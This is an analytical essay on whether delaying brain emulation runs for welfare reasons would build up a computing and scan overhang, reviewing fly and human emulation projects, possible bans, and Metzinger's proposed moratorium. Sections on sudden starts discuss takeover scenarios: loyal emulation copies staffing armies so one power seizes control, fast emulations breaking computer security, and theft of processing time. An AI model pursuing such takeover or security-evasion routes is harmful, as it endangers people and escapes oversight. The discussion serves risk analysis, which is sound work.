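# Would delaying brain emulation on welfare grounds build up an overhang?

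## What brain emulation needs, and what holding back runs would mean

Whole brain emulation (emulation for short) means building a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's workings closely enough to behave as that brain would. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew up a roadmap for it in 2008. Nobody has yet emulated any animal's brain, not even a worm's or a fly's. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it.

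An emulation of a brain that can suffer may be able to suffer too, so some ethicists would delay emulations until people know how to protect their welfare. The objection is that scanning and computing would keep improving during the delay, creating a stock of unused capacity, or overhang. When the delay ended, a very large number of emulations could start at once, which might be worse for them and for everyone else than an early, slow beginning. Whether an overhang would build up depends on what an emulation needs, since only some of those things can be stockpiled.

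### From a brain to a run

An emulation begins with a scan, a record of one brain's structure detailed enough to build the emulation from. Researchers fix a dead brain chemically, cut it into sections that are often only tens of nanometres thick, and image every section, usually with an electron microscope. Software lines up the images and traces each neuron through them, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses that join them. The process destroys the brain. It also produces a lot of data. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate about one exabyte (a million terabytes) for a mouse brain and at least two thousand times that for a human brain.

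A scan cannot run by itself. A wiring diagram gives the connections and the number of synapses in each, but not, as Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, points out, how strong or how fast they are, or under what chemical conditions they work. Neuron models have to supply the rest. These are the equations that say how brain cells and synapses respond and change. The simplest one in common use is the leaky integrate-and-fire model. Each incoming spike pushes a cell's voltage up or down, the voltage leaks back towards its resting level, and if it reaches a threshold the cell fires and resets. In the fly models described below, the push that one neuron gives another is

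push = sign × number of synapses × fixed weight,

where the sign is positive for an excitatory neuron and negative for an inhibitory one. The weight is the same for every synapse in the animal. Muñoz Arias set it at 0.275 millivolts for one fly and 0.18 for another because those were the largest values that kept the network's activity selective. Nobody had measured them.

More realistic equations track ion channels and divide each cell into compartments, so they need many more numbers, which are hard to read off a scan. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, note that similar-looking synapses can behave differently, and that an electron microscope image may not show whether a synapse is active or silent. They want to train a machine-learning system to translate molecular images of tissue into the missing numbers. Training it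 would require samples that have been tested while alive and imaged in molecular detail, and no large standard collection of such samples exists.

Neuron models aren't enough without a scan either, because they describe brain cells in general rather than a particular brain. Computing power isn't enough without both. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) reports that a single 1980s chip could run about 2,000 simple digital neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, but there is still no accurate digital worm. Schons, who led the work on the 2025 report, concludes that the main difficulty is getting the data to set the neuron models correctly, more than storing or running them.

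With all three, one can run the emulation, that is, execute it so that the modelled brain is active. The computer repeatedly updates the state of each neuron and passes spikes between neurons.

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation, which only matches a system's outputs, from emulation, which matches them by reproducing their internal causes. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary is not an emulation of the diarist, even if it writes just like them. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

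A generic brain simulation falls between the two. It has brain-like neurons, perhaps in the right number, but average or guessed wiring. Schons expects even the first human models to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains to get enough. A pooled model would not behave like any particular person, but we would still face much the same question about whether it could suffer.

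The welfare concern applies to running an emulation and hardly at all to storing one. Pain occurs in an active nervous system, and a stored emulation is inactive. A run would recreate the brain's activity, including whatever accompanies pain or fear in the original. Whether anyone would feel it is disputed. If experience depends on the pattern of activity, a close enough copy of the pattern should have it, but if it depends on living tissue or on some physical property of the brain, a computer may have none. Someone who is unsure between these views therefore has a reason to worry about running an emulation.

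### Where the work stands in 2026

Among animals with more than a few hundred neurons, brain emulation is furthest along in the fruit fly. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned the wiring diagram of an adult fly's brain into a network of 127,400 integrate-and-fire neurons (often reported as 140,000). When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the signal reached the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. This happened in every simulation with the real connection weights and in one of 100 with shuffled weights. They then used the model to predict which of 106 neuron types would make the proboscis extend, and tested the predictions by activating each type with light in living flies. The predictions were right for 101 types. The model also identified the circuit a fly uses to groom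 its antennae.

That is a good result for a model built from one constant and a wiring diagram, but the model is still far from emulating a fly. All its neurons are silent until someone stimulates them, so activating an inhibitory neuron on its own has no effect, which may explain some of the wrong predictions. The model also leaves out neuromodulation, the slower chemical signals that change how circuits respond.

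Most work in 2026 has gone into giving such networks a body. In March the startup Eon Systems said it had connected a complete fly brain emulation to a simulated body and planned to emulate a mouse within two years. The Decoder noted in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* that the brain model came from the 2024 paper and that the company had not released the new part, the link to the body. In October *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) reported a network of 172,433 neurons covering the brain and nerve cord. The network walked a simulated fly to 95% of 32 odour sources, compared with 18% for a network with scrambled connections.

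Muñoz Arias rebuilt that setup a month later and found that a hand-written rule did the navigating. The network supplied only one number to that rule, the balance between approach and avoidance. Scrambling the wiring would spoil that number, so the gap between 95% and 18% is weak evidence that the connectome can steer a fly. In his own tests on the whole nervous systems of a female and a male fly, the wiring alone made the proboscis extend in response to sugar and a leg resist when pushed. But the simulated flies needed engineered controllers to stay upright, walk on six legs or fly stably.

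Lifelike behaviour is poor evidence of a faithful emulation. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a worm's wiring diagram to a fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The result walked like a fly, but they call it biologically meaningless.

A consortium has recorded the activity of about 70,000 neurons in a single larval zebrafish and then scanned the same animal's brain. Schons wrote that the group expected to finish the wiring diagram in 2026. Most other projects don't have both activity and structure data from the same individual.

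No complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain exists. The largest densely reconstructed piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons, out of some 70 million in the whole brain. Models of the mouse brain therefore either cover single regions or rely on guesses about the wiring. In May 2026, for example, the Allen Institute mentioned a model of a column of visual cortex with 230,000 neurons. One simulation of the whole mouse cortex ran nine million detailed neurons on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, although scanning is still far from showing how to connect them.

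The same mismatch is clearest at human scale. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulation at Fudan University in Shanghai with 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons on 14,012 graphics chips. Schons dates the effort to 2024. One second of brain activity took between 65 and 119 seconds to compute, depending on how often the neurons fired, so the usual figure of 1/120 of real speed is the slowest case. The team estimated the wiring from MRI scans of one author. They gave each small block of his brain neurons in proportion to its grey matter, and calculated the odds of a connection between blocks from the visible fibre tracts. They assumed that all long-range connections were excitatory. The model does not learn, and it has roughly a tenth to a fifth as many synapses per neuron as a human brain. After fitting, its activity had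 a correlation of 0.93 with the author's resting brain scans, but the average fell to 0.53 in a picture-rating task.

The Fudan model is the size of a human brain but doesn't reproduce any person's wiring. *CerebroSim* (2026) has since presented a simulator at the scale of 100 trillion synapses, about twice the Fudan number. Human brain scans have not kept up with computing. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has imaged finely enough to see synapses is about a cubic millimetre.

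### What a restriction could forbid

A restriction on runs is a rule or norm, meant to protect emulations' welfare, that forbids or limits running them. It could be a law, a funder's condition or a custom among laboratories. Other research, such as scanning brains, recording from them and building computers, could continue without restriction.

The broadest ban would forbid all runs. It would first need a definition of an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues set a minimum that includes a verified connectome, neurons with several compartments, connections that grow and disappear, and interacting chemical signals. The fly models of 2026 don't meet that minimum, so a ban that used it would stop no current work. A ban on every model built from a connectome would stop all the fly work described above. It would also slow progress on the neuron models, because researchers find errors in them by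 running them and comparing the results with the animal.

A narrower rule would allow emulations of small animals and forbid runs above some threshold. Neuron count is the obvious but crude measure, with flies at about 140,000 and mice at 70 million. It would class the Fudan model with human beings, although the model's wiring isn't copied from any person's brain. A threshold by species would also have trouble with this model, because somebody would have to decide whether a model belongs to a species when the two share little more than a neuron count.

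A ban only on human runs would let the whole animal programme continue. Researchers could perfect their neuron models on flies and mice while human scans and computers accumulated. This version of the ban fits the overhang argument best, because everything needed for a human run could be ready on the day the ban ended.

The last possibility is to allow runs but forbid copying. A laboratory could run one emulation of a scanned brain but could not start a second from the same file. This rule would limit the number of emulations without delaying the first. But copying a file needs no new scan, so if the rule lapsed, the supply of computers would be the main limit on how many copies appeared.

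No such restriction is known to be in force, for flies or for anything larger. Practice in 2026 was relaxed. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) recounts how hobbyists connected the wiring diagram of a male fly's nervous system, released by the Janelia research campus, to the video games Doom and Minecraft, a robot and a simulated trading account. Someone on Reddit worried that the virtual fly was being tortured. Mineault, a neuroscientist, replied that nobody had uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious. He also found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could inspect did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. His confidence seems fair given how much these models leave out, but it would not be justified for a model that left out much less.

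### Compute overhang and scan overhang

Compute overhang is the computing capacity available when emulations may first run, minus what the first one needs. At 2,000 neurons per chip, the 2024 fly model would have taken about 64 chips of the 1980s. Today it fits on a home gaming computer, and *FPGAFly* (2026) describes a fly connectome of 166,700 neurons on a single reprogrammable chip. Suppose a rule had forbidden running fly emulations until now, and a laboratory owns 64 gaming computers on the day the rule ends. The first fly needs one computer, so the other 63 are compute overhang, and the laboratory could be running 64 flies by that evening.

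An overhang can build up without any rule delaying emulation. Computers able to emulate a fly's brain were common before anyone had its wiring diagram, and the burst of hobby projects in September 2026 happened because people already had the machines when the diagram became available.

Scan overhang is a stock of scans that could be run as soon as running them is allowed and possible. Researchers nearly have such a stock for the worm. Laboratories have published about ten complete wiring diagrams of its nervous system, each from a different animal, but nobody can turn them into emulations because the neuron models are not good enough. If good enough models became available, and the existing diagrams recorded enough detail for them, emulations of about ten different worms could start immediately.

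Spare computers would allow more copies to run, even from a single template, while stored scans would add different individuals, each with its own memories if the scan captured them. Unlike spare computers, stored scans can also turn out to be unusable. Kording and colleagues argue that wiring without molecular detail is not enough to recover how neurons behave, and they cite the fly connectome as an example. Even a huge archive of human brains scanned without that detail might contain nothing that anyone could run.

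## The case for running early: delay makes the arrival sudden

People who object to delaying emulation runs worry about what will happen when somebody starts using all the spare computers and stored scans.

1. People hold back emulation runs for the sake of the emulations' welfare.
2. Scanning and computing keep improving in the meantime, because the restriction doesn't cover them.
3. The restriction ends, whether by plan, by repeal or because somebody breaks it.
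4. Copying an emulation costs very little beyond the computer that runs it.
5. A very large number of emulations therefore start at about the same time.
6. A sudden start on that scale is worse for the emulations, and more dangerous for everyone else, than a start with a few emulations and gradual growth.

If all of that is right, a rule meant to protect emulations could leave them worse off than no rule at all.

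Among published work, *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) comes closest to stating this argument. Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 researchers, forecasters and other specialists about digital minds, which they define as computer systems capable of subjective experience, including any brain simulations with that capacity. They asked whether a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040 would be good or bad. One reason participants gave against it was that computing power and technical ability would build up during the pause, so digital minds might then appear suddenly and in large numbers before institutions were ready. Another was that society would lose the chance to experiment gradually while little was at stake.

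That covers almost every step in the list except the stored scans. But it doesn't seem to have persuaded many participants. Only 8 of the 65 who answered thought a moratorium would be bad, and the median answer was 5 on a scale from 1 (definitely bad) to 7 (definitely good).

Nobody seems to have published the whole argument as it applies to emulations. It has to be put together from other work, most of which is about danger to people rather than the welfare of emulations, and about how fast to do the research rather than whether to forbid running emulations.

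The premise about copying is the easiest to support. *Replication Ethics* (2017) points out that scanning one brain and copying the emulation N times would take fewer resources than scanning and emulating N brains. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) add that emulations would need vastly more computing to develop than to run, and they expect that companies could mass-produce them soon after making the first. They take this as a reason for delay, because a company that mistreated one emulation could soon be mistreating many.

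### The years that a delay removes

Suppose, for illustration, that the first human emulation needs a computer that costs a billion dollars, and that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every two years. If running emulations is legal from the start, a billion dollars buys enough computing for one in the first year, 32 after ten years and about 1,000 after twenty. If it is banned for those twenty years, the same money buys enough for about 1,000 on the day the ban ends. In general, a delay of T years multiplies the number that can start at once by 2^(T/d), where d is the doubling time in years.

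But a billion dollars buys the same amount of computing in the twentieth year with or without the ban. The delay removes the years when there could only be a few emulations, without making the later population any larger.

The case for running early depends on how people would use the extra twenty years. They might learn what distresses an emulation, pass laws, and discover that a laboratory is treating its emulations cruelly when it has three of them rather than three thousand. If they wouldn't use the time this way, starting early only adds more runs, with whatever suffering they contain.

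Years under a ban count towards T only from the date when somebody could otherwise have run an emulation. Before then, computing power would have accumulated with or without the ban. If a ban passed in 2026 and ended in 2070, and emulation became possible in 2060, only ten of the ban's forty-four years would add to the overhang.

### Slow processors and stolen processing time

The best-known argument for reaching emulation quickly comes from Eckersley and Sandberg's *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014). They ask whether emulation has predictable features that could make it catastrophically dangerous, and whether policy could make it safer. They answer that the danger probably depends on the order in which the necessary technologies arrive. Broadly, they think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its impact more gradual.

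An emulation on slow processors is expensive and may think more slowly than a person, and anyone who wants a second one has to pay for another large machine. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018), which is mainly about whom to emulate first, also recommends doing the research as soon as possible, so that limited computing power acts as a natural barrier once somebody has emulated a human brain.

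Eckersley and Sandberg also connect the danger to computer security. An emulation is software, so someone who breaks into a computer could run one there without paying for the machine. They judge emulation comparatively safe if computer owners can in practice stop others from stealing processing time, but more likely to destabilise relations between states if such theft is easy.

With good security, the number of emulations that start when a ban ends depends on how many machines people are willing to buy or rent, but with bad security it depends on how many sufficiently powerful machines are vulnerable, which could be far more. A government might plan to license a hundred runs in the first year and find that thieves had started ten thousand. Bad security would also be a problem after an early start, but thieves would have fewer and slower machines to steal.

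Eckersley and Sandberg's recommendation on openness also depends on security. They think that making the technology open would be safer if people can secure the computers that run emulations, but that it may be more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They point to some arguments that these computers can be secured, and so tentatively favour open scientific methods and free, open-source software.

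The advice to share work openly looks less attractive once there is a ban. Suppose researchers had published all their software and a few good scans while runs were illegal. Anyone with a large enough computer could then start an emulation as soon as the ban ended, or illegally before then. If a few laboratories had kept the software to themselves, the authorities would at least know whom to watch. Openness probably helps most when many groups can learn from actual runs, and a ban prevents those runs.

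### Why late software makes for a sharp start

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) worked out the same idea for AI in general. They were replying to people who predicted human-level AI from hardware growth alone. These people expected computers as powerful as a human brain to become cheap within a few decades, and the software to make them intelligent to follow within about twenty years.

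Sandberg summarised their reply in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). By "singularity" he means explosive growth in machine intelligence. He and Shulman found that better hardware improves AI, but that the link is weak in many fields. Computing capacity had grown about a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without a comparable gain in intelligence. Software may have its own bottleneck, because it depends on rare insights and on experiments that must run in sequence. Sandberg doubts that 10,000 people working for one year could achieve more than 1,000 people working for ten.

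How suddenly human-level AI arrives depends on whether hardware or software was the last thing missing. If it was hardware, the first system will run on about the largest computer its builders can afford. Little capacity will be left for more copies, so growth can go no faster than people can add computers. If it was software, hardware will have gone on improving long after it was good enough. As soon as the software works, its owners can run many copies, or faster or larger versions. An early arrival should therefore be fairly gradual and a late one sharp. Sandberg says it looks hard to argue coherently for an arrival that is both late and smooth.

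He then says of emulation that anyone who expects AI software to come late could try to start emulation earlier, while hardware is still the limit, by working harder on scanning and the relevant neuroscience. But he admits that the neuroscience might stall instead. Computers would then become more powerful than emulation requires, creating a hardware overhang there too.

A ban on runs could have the same effect as a missing insight, since either way the computers are ready and the emulations aren't running. But part of Sandberg's worry about a late breakthrough is that it would surprise societies that had stopped expecting it after years of disappointment. His later work on when emulation might arrive, *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014), makes the same point about a sudden breakthrough in neuroscience. The end of a ban needn't surprise anyone. If the law gives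 a date, people can prepare, and if animal runs stay legal, a working mouse emulation would be a warning that a human one was close. A planned ending could still release a huge number of emulations, but it would be much less of a shock than the breakthrough Shulman and Sandberg had in mind. A ban that collapsed without notice would be closer to their case.

A ban could also remove another reason to expect emulation to arrive slowly. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), as summarised in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), gives three reasons to think emulation is a safer route to human-level machine intelligence than the alternatives. One is that emulation is a brute-force method that needs massive investment in equipment for recording and scanning brains, so its takeoff should be slower. That argument holds if people run emulations as soon as the equipment allows. If they spend twenty years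 building scanners and filling archives while runs are illegal, the slow stage will be over before the first emulation starts.

An early start might also fail to give anyone much time, because the overhang could still be large. Shulman and Sandberg assume that an early project would use nearly all its computing to run a single system. But if Bradley and Saad are right that development takes vastly more computing than running, the laboratory that finishes the first emulation will already own enough machines to run many more. In their fictional example, a company puts one emulation through the equivalent of millions of years of trial and error before it behaves like a person. Machines that can do that in a reasonable time can run many copies afterwards. The overhang would still be smaller than after a late start.

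### How a sudden start could endanger people

The simplest danger is economic. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) assumes that emulations could replace people in almost any mental work. As long as renting a computer costs less than a skilled emulation can earn, somebody can make money by starting another copy. The extra copies push wages down and the price of computing up until the two are equal. Shulman draws on Robin Hanson's economic models to suggest that the economy might double every few weeks or less while wages for most jobs fall below what a human needs to live on.

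When computers are scarce, emulations can replace workers only as fast as factories make more computers. One occupation after another would become cheaper to staff with emulations, and people could change taxes or benefits as they saw this happen. After a long ban, the computers might already exist. Wages in many occupations could then fall within months, because adding emulations would only require copying files.

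Spare computing could also make emulations faster instead of more numerous, but only as far as programmers can divide a brain's work among processors. At a hundred times human speed, an emulation would wait what felt like almost two years for a regulator who took a week to answer its complaint. The same speed would be alarming in a group of emulations looking for weaknesses in computer security, because they could make years of progress while the people defending the machines did a month's work.

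Shulman mainly discusses what happens when many copies of one person cooperate. He calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. He thinks such groups would have a large economic advantage and describes how it would arise.

An emulation's owner could save its state regularly and pick out the one in which it worked best, when it was rested and interested in the job. The owner would start a fresh copy from that state for each short task and delete it afterwards. Shulman thinks this might make emulations several times as productive at anything they can do in under an hour. The owner could also try different training methods on thousands or millions of copies, keep those that performed best and delete the rest. Members of a superorganism would agree to all this, while emulations that care about their own survival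 would resist it.

Shulman gives some reasons to think such people exist. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. He concedes that this is a question about one's future self, not about copies living at the same time. But other people might accept deletion for a cause, as a soldier accepts death, if their remaining copies could carry on their projects. In a competitive market, emulations would earn just enough to pay for their computing. Even a modest advantage would let the self-sacrificing ones outbid the others for computing, and they could become most of the population.

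The political danger comes from the emulations' loyalty. A group could test one emulation thoroughly, copy it billions of times to staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force, and replace each copy with a fresh one before its opinions had time to change. Shulman thinks this would make it easier for a single power with objectionable values to take over the world and stay in power. He also thinks rival states could use emulations to enforce a treaty, with joint inspection teams made up of copies that each side trusted. If the teams were regularly reset to a saved state, they couldn't take military secrets home. The same kind of agreement might stop competition between emulations from gradually destroying everything people value.

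Hanson wasn't convinced by this argument. In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, he observes that organisms and human organisations share values closely on a small scale, such as within a team or firm, but much less on a large one. Copies that do different jobs have to adapt to them, and it may be hard to merge what they have learned into one mind. A group that kept returning to the same saved copy would therefore innovate less. He also thinks that property, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains Shulman describes. An emulation could agree before its creation to end its life when it could no longer pay to keep running, without being devoted to any group. Hanson expects groups of cooperating copies to be somewhat larger than today's organisations, but sees no reason for them to reach the scale of a civilisation.

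Hanson's criticism works well against a superorganism that runs the world, but less well against one that runs a country's army, where uniform loyalty matters more than innovation. On Shulman's account, these groups form because emulations are cheap, and emulations will become cheap with or without a delay. But after an early start, there would be a period when nobody could afford to run and delete a million copies, and a government could use it to ban the practice. After a long delay, copies might be cheap enough to do this on the first day.

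States would have reasons to hurry. If economies doubled every three weeks, a country that started twelve weeks before an equal rival would have an economy sixteen times as large by the time the rival began. Shulman thinks such a lead could allow one country to disarm the others. He also imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction, where a first strike would destroy the victim completely but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. That loss would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but it would deter a superorganism much less reliably, because the superorganism could replace the lost copies as soon as it had built new computers and would think the loss no worse than everyday deletion.

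This rivalry also affects how a ban is likely to end. Shulman expects countries that restrict emulation to come under pressure from any that don't, and some may drop their rules to avoid falling behind. Caviola and Saad's participants raised a similar problem with a moratorium that some countries refused to join. The ban might then end during a race, when governments have little patience for welfare rules and the strongest incentive to use the spare computers. The overhang argument is most convincing for people who expect a ban to end this way.

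### Stored scans change who gets copied

Most of these harms come from spare computing rather than stored scans. Suppose a laboratory has enough computers for 10,000 emulations. It can run 10,000 copies of one person from a single scan or 10,000 different people from 10,000 scans, so storing more scans doesn't raise the total.

Eckersley and Sandberg suggest that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. They call this prediction weaker than the one about processors and say it depends more on the scenario. They also want emulation to begin gradually, which seems to conflict with wanting more emulations at the start. The most likely explanation is that they care about how varied the first emulations are. Sandberg's 2014 paper notes that if scanning is the last technology to arrive, a few brains may become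 the templates for many emulations.

Having only a few templates is dangerous for the reasons Shulman gives. Copies of one person begin with the same motives and loyalties, so they can easily act together, and they all share any flaw in the original. If the first 10,000 emulations came from 10,000 people in different countries, they would be much less likely to form a single bloc. An emulation with bad intentions would be surrounded by others that didn't share them.

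But a stock of scans doesn't guarantee that variety. In Bradley and Saad's story, a company spends years collecting high-resolution scans from volunteers, then uses thousands of them to build a single composite emulation, Emma. It sells copies of her to everyone, with special editions for armies and totalitarian regimes. Hanson likewise expects all the workers in some range of jobs to be copies of one intensively trained emulation. If employers behave like this, most of the archive will stay in storage, and the scans will have done little for safety.

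Still, it would be a mistake to treat spare computers and stored scans as one danger and try to reduce both. Suppose a government worried about a backlog banned scanning as well as runs, but let the computer industry carry on. When the ban ended, the country would have just as much spare computing as if it had banned only runs, but far fewer people to copy, which would make Shulman's scenario more likely. It is less clear which policy would be better for the emulations themselves, since a large archive also means that more individuals could come to harm.

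### Bringing the dangers forward

Running emulations early also brings their dangers forward, and may add others. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that researchers would probably produce partial emulations on the way to complete ones. Other people could then take the brain's algorithms from these and build superhuman AI, which the essay argues would most likely wipe out humanity. It concedes that if another group had already worked out the dangerous algorithms, an emulation project wouldn't add much to the danger, and racing to finish it might be worthwhile.

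This is a serious objection to Eckersley and Sandberg's advice to hurry, but a weaker objection to allowing runs. Even under a ban on human runs, laboratories could still make partial emulations of mice and publish the results.

Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* gives the usual reply that people who face such dangers earlier can deal with them while the AI is more manageable. It also reports a discussion in which Sandberg and the neuroscientist Randal Koene concluded that emulation research wouldn't necessarily help AI research very much. People can copy a brain without understanding how it thinks, just as they can copy a book in a language they can't read. In his 2010 post, Sandberg went further and said that if emulation did lead to AI, this would be relatively good, because the AI would arrive while hardware was still scarce.

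The reply holds only if early emulations would remain few for a while. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon describes emulation as "not a stable resting point", but says it may help people build safe AI. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work people do.) Even a small number of emulated engineers could speed up the design of better computers, which would then run more emulated engineers. The early period with few emulations might therefore last months rather than years.

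Sandberg made only a modest claim for starting early, that "at least we get more time to try". He wrote that in 2010, and he and Eckersley recommended haste in 2014. Computers have improved a great deal since then, but still nobody can emulate a worm. Some of the gradual start they hoped for is already gone, even without a ban.

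## The case for waiting until welfare can be protected

Sandberg and Eckersley recommended haste in 2014. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, published the same year, Sandberg also asked how people should treat the emulations themselves. Laboratories will probably emulate animals before people, and the moral status of an emulated mouse is uncertain. According to BioEdge, a bioethics news site, Sandberg proposes that people assume an emulation may have all the "mental properties" of the animal it copies and treat it accordingly.

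Under the rule, researchers should act as though an emulated mouse might feel pain, whether or not it does, because the risk of hurting an animal matters more than some wasted effort. In an example from the paper, quoted in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, pinching the simulated tail is cruel if pinching the real one is. IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015) summarises a talk in which he applied the same reasoning to laboratories, saying that an experiment too painful for a living animal may also be too painful for its emulation.

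An emulation may be easier to protect than a living animal. Gizmodo reported Sandberg's suggestion of giving virtual mice virtual painkillers, and he has also raised the possibility of leaving out the brain's pain systems. A virtual painkiller could act exactly where the programmer wanted and would never wear off, but the model must contain something for it to act on. Morphine binds to receptors that change how neurons signal, and a model that represents each synapse only as a fixed weight has no receptors. The only way to relieve pain in a model that simple would be to silence the neurons responsible, which would require knowing which neurons those are.

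### Stopping, storing and deleting

The analogy with living animals is less help with death, because a living animal can't be paused and resumed. When a laboratory stops a run, it can save the emulation's last state in a file and resume it a minute or a century later. Any pain stops with the run, although it will return if the run resumes from the same moment. Deleting the file is closer to killing, but an identical copy may still exist on another machine. BioEdge asks whether the emulated animal is dead in that case, and whether people who keep deleting copies are respecting its dignity.

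How much it matters to delete a copy may depend on how long the copies have run separately. Deleting one of two copies of a mouse a second after they parted destroys a second of memory, while deleting it after a year destroys a year of memory that exists nowhere else.

If a restriction begins when some emulations are already running, a government could halt them all without destroying any, provided that it made laboratories save their final states. Bradley and Saad are less reassured by backups, because somebody has to choose which moments to save and nobody can guarantee that the archive will survive. They also argue that backups reduce wrongful destruction only by increasing wrongful creation.

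### Haste and care in Sandberg's work

Sandberg doesn't want emulation experiments to end, according to an article carried by MacSurfer. His rule sets conditions on how people run emulations, and a laboratory that met them could start at once, so the rule is compatible with moving quickly, at least for animals. When he says in Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one* that "we don't want to climb to the heavens on a pile of corpses", he is warning against harmful methods, not objecting to emulation itself.

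The slow processors that Eckersley and Sandberg wanted for people's safety might also help the emulations. An emulation running at a hundredth of normal speed would experience only 36 seconds in an hour, so staff who checked it hourly could stop a bad run before the emulation had experienced a minute of it.

Eckersley and Sandberg's preference for open-source software is harder to reconcile with protecting the welfare of emulations, because an ethics committee can supervise a university laboratory but not a hobbyist who has downloaded a mouse emulation.

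Sandberg can be both quick and careful with mouse emulations, but with human emulations he would have to give up some speed. Under his rule, researchers should treat a human emulation as they would a human research subject. No ethics committee would approve an operation likely to leave its first patients brain-damaged and unable to communicate, and the first human emulations could easily turn out that way. Following the rule would in effect restrict human runs until animal emulations had become reliable, and nobody can say how long that would take.

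### A moratorium until 2050

In *Artificial Suffering*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2021) calls for a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create consciousness in machines or knowingly risks creating it.

Thomas Metzinger argues that nobody can calculate the risk of creating machines that suffer, because there is no good theory of consciousness and no theory of suffering that would apply to any kind of hardware. The possible harm is very large, because conscious machines could one day far outnumber people. He calls such an outcome a second explosion of suffering, the first having come with the evolution of animals with complex nervous systems. He thinks it unethical to take an incalculable risk of that size. He also thinks preventing suffering matters more than increasing happiness, so the prospect of many happy machines wouldn't justify the risk.

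Metzinger's ban would cover human brain emulations, although he never mentions them, because they would run on artificial hardware and their makers would know that they might be conscious. Whether it would cover fly emulations is less clear, because the ban applies to people who *knowingly* take the risk. Mineault, who is sure that virtual flies aren't conscious, could keep running them, but a colleague with doubts would break the ban by running the same program.

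Whether the ban would stop a brain scan depends on the scan's purpose. Scanning a brain to study Alzheimer's disease neither aims at machine consciousness nor risks it, but scanning the same brain in order to run it later is arguably research that aims at a conscious machine, even if the two files are identical. The ban might shrink the archives that companies build for emulation, but it would not affect medical archives or the computer industry, so spare computing power would build up much as the overhang argument predicts.

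The 2050 end date is provisional. Metzinger pairs the ban with a duty to fund research on artificial suffering, and the results could justify ending the ban sooner, narrowing it step by step or extending it. In his last sentence, he writes that the ban should run until 2050 "or until we know what we are doing".

To start that research, he sets out four conditions that any system must meet before it can suffer. It must be conscious. It must have a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences the suffering as its own. It must have states that it wants to end. And it must experience those states as real, without being able to recognise them as representations. If engineers block any one of these conditions, he argues, the system can't suffer. He imagines machines that identify only with awareness itself, and so register damage without anyone being troubled by it. *On the ethics of constructing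 conscious AI* (2023) takes up his argument and doubts that anything could regulate behaviour as pain does without the suffering.

Most designs for minds that can't suffer are unavailable for emulation. A faithful copy of a human brain includes whatever self-model the person had, and an engineer who removed it would no longer have an emulation of that person. More time might let AI designers build minds that can't suffer, but it would mainly help emulation developers detect and relieve pain.

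*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) calls Metzinger's proposed moratorium unsound as it stands because it rests on a category error, a mistake about what kind of thing something is. An earlier version of the paper accepted the proposal as a general warning against uncontrolled AI development. If the alleged error is to apply a word for what living things feel to machines, the objection assumes that machines can't suffer. Metzinger claims only that nobody knows whether they will, and a critic would have to be nearly certain that they won't to remove that reason for caution. The objection is also less persuasive for emulations than for other AI, because an emulation reproduces the processes that produce pain behaviour in an animal.

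A 2024 review of that earlier version adds that Metzinger's reasoning would also require a massive reduction in the human population. This is awkward for anyone who puts preventing suffering first, since every new child will suffer somewhat. But the moratorium can be defended on the weaker claim that people shouldn't create minds while they have no idea what those minds will feel. That claim doesn't rule out having children, because parents have some idea of what a child's life will be like.

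### How someone might know what an emulation feels

Bradley and Saad had earlier proposed a way to find out, which they call Access, Monitor, Prevent. It relies on a thought experiment from the philosopher David Chalmers, in which surgeons gradually replace the neurons of someone looking at a red apple with chips that do the same job. If the finished chip brain sees green, the colour must have changed somewhere along the way, and a surgeon who swapped the parts back and forth across that point could make the patient's experience alternate between red and green. The patient would still report an ordinary red apple, because the chips work just as the neurons did. Each swap can involve up to a tenth of the brain, so a large difference in experience can't easily be spread over thousands of tiny steps.

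The two philosophers find it implausible that a rational person could miss such a change. They conclude that the chip brain's experiences must be much like the original's. If so, researchers can use what neuroscientists know about human pain to tell from an emulation's activity whether it is suffering, and then keep it out of those states.

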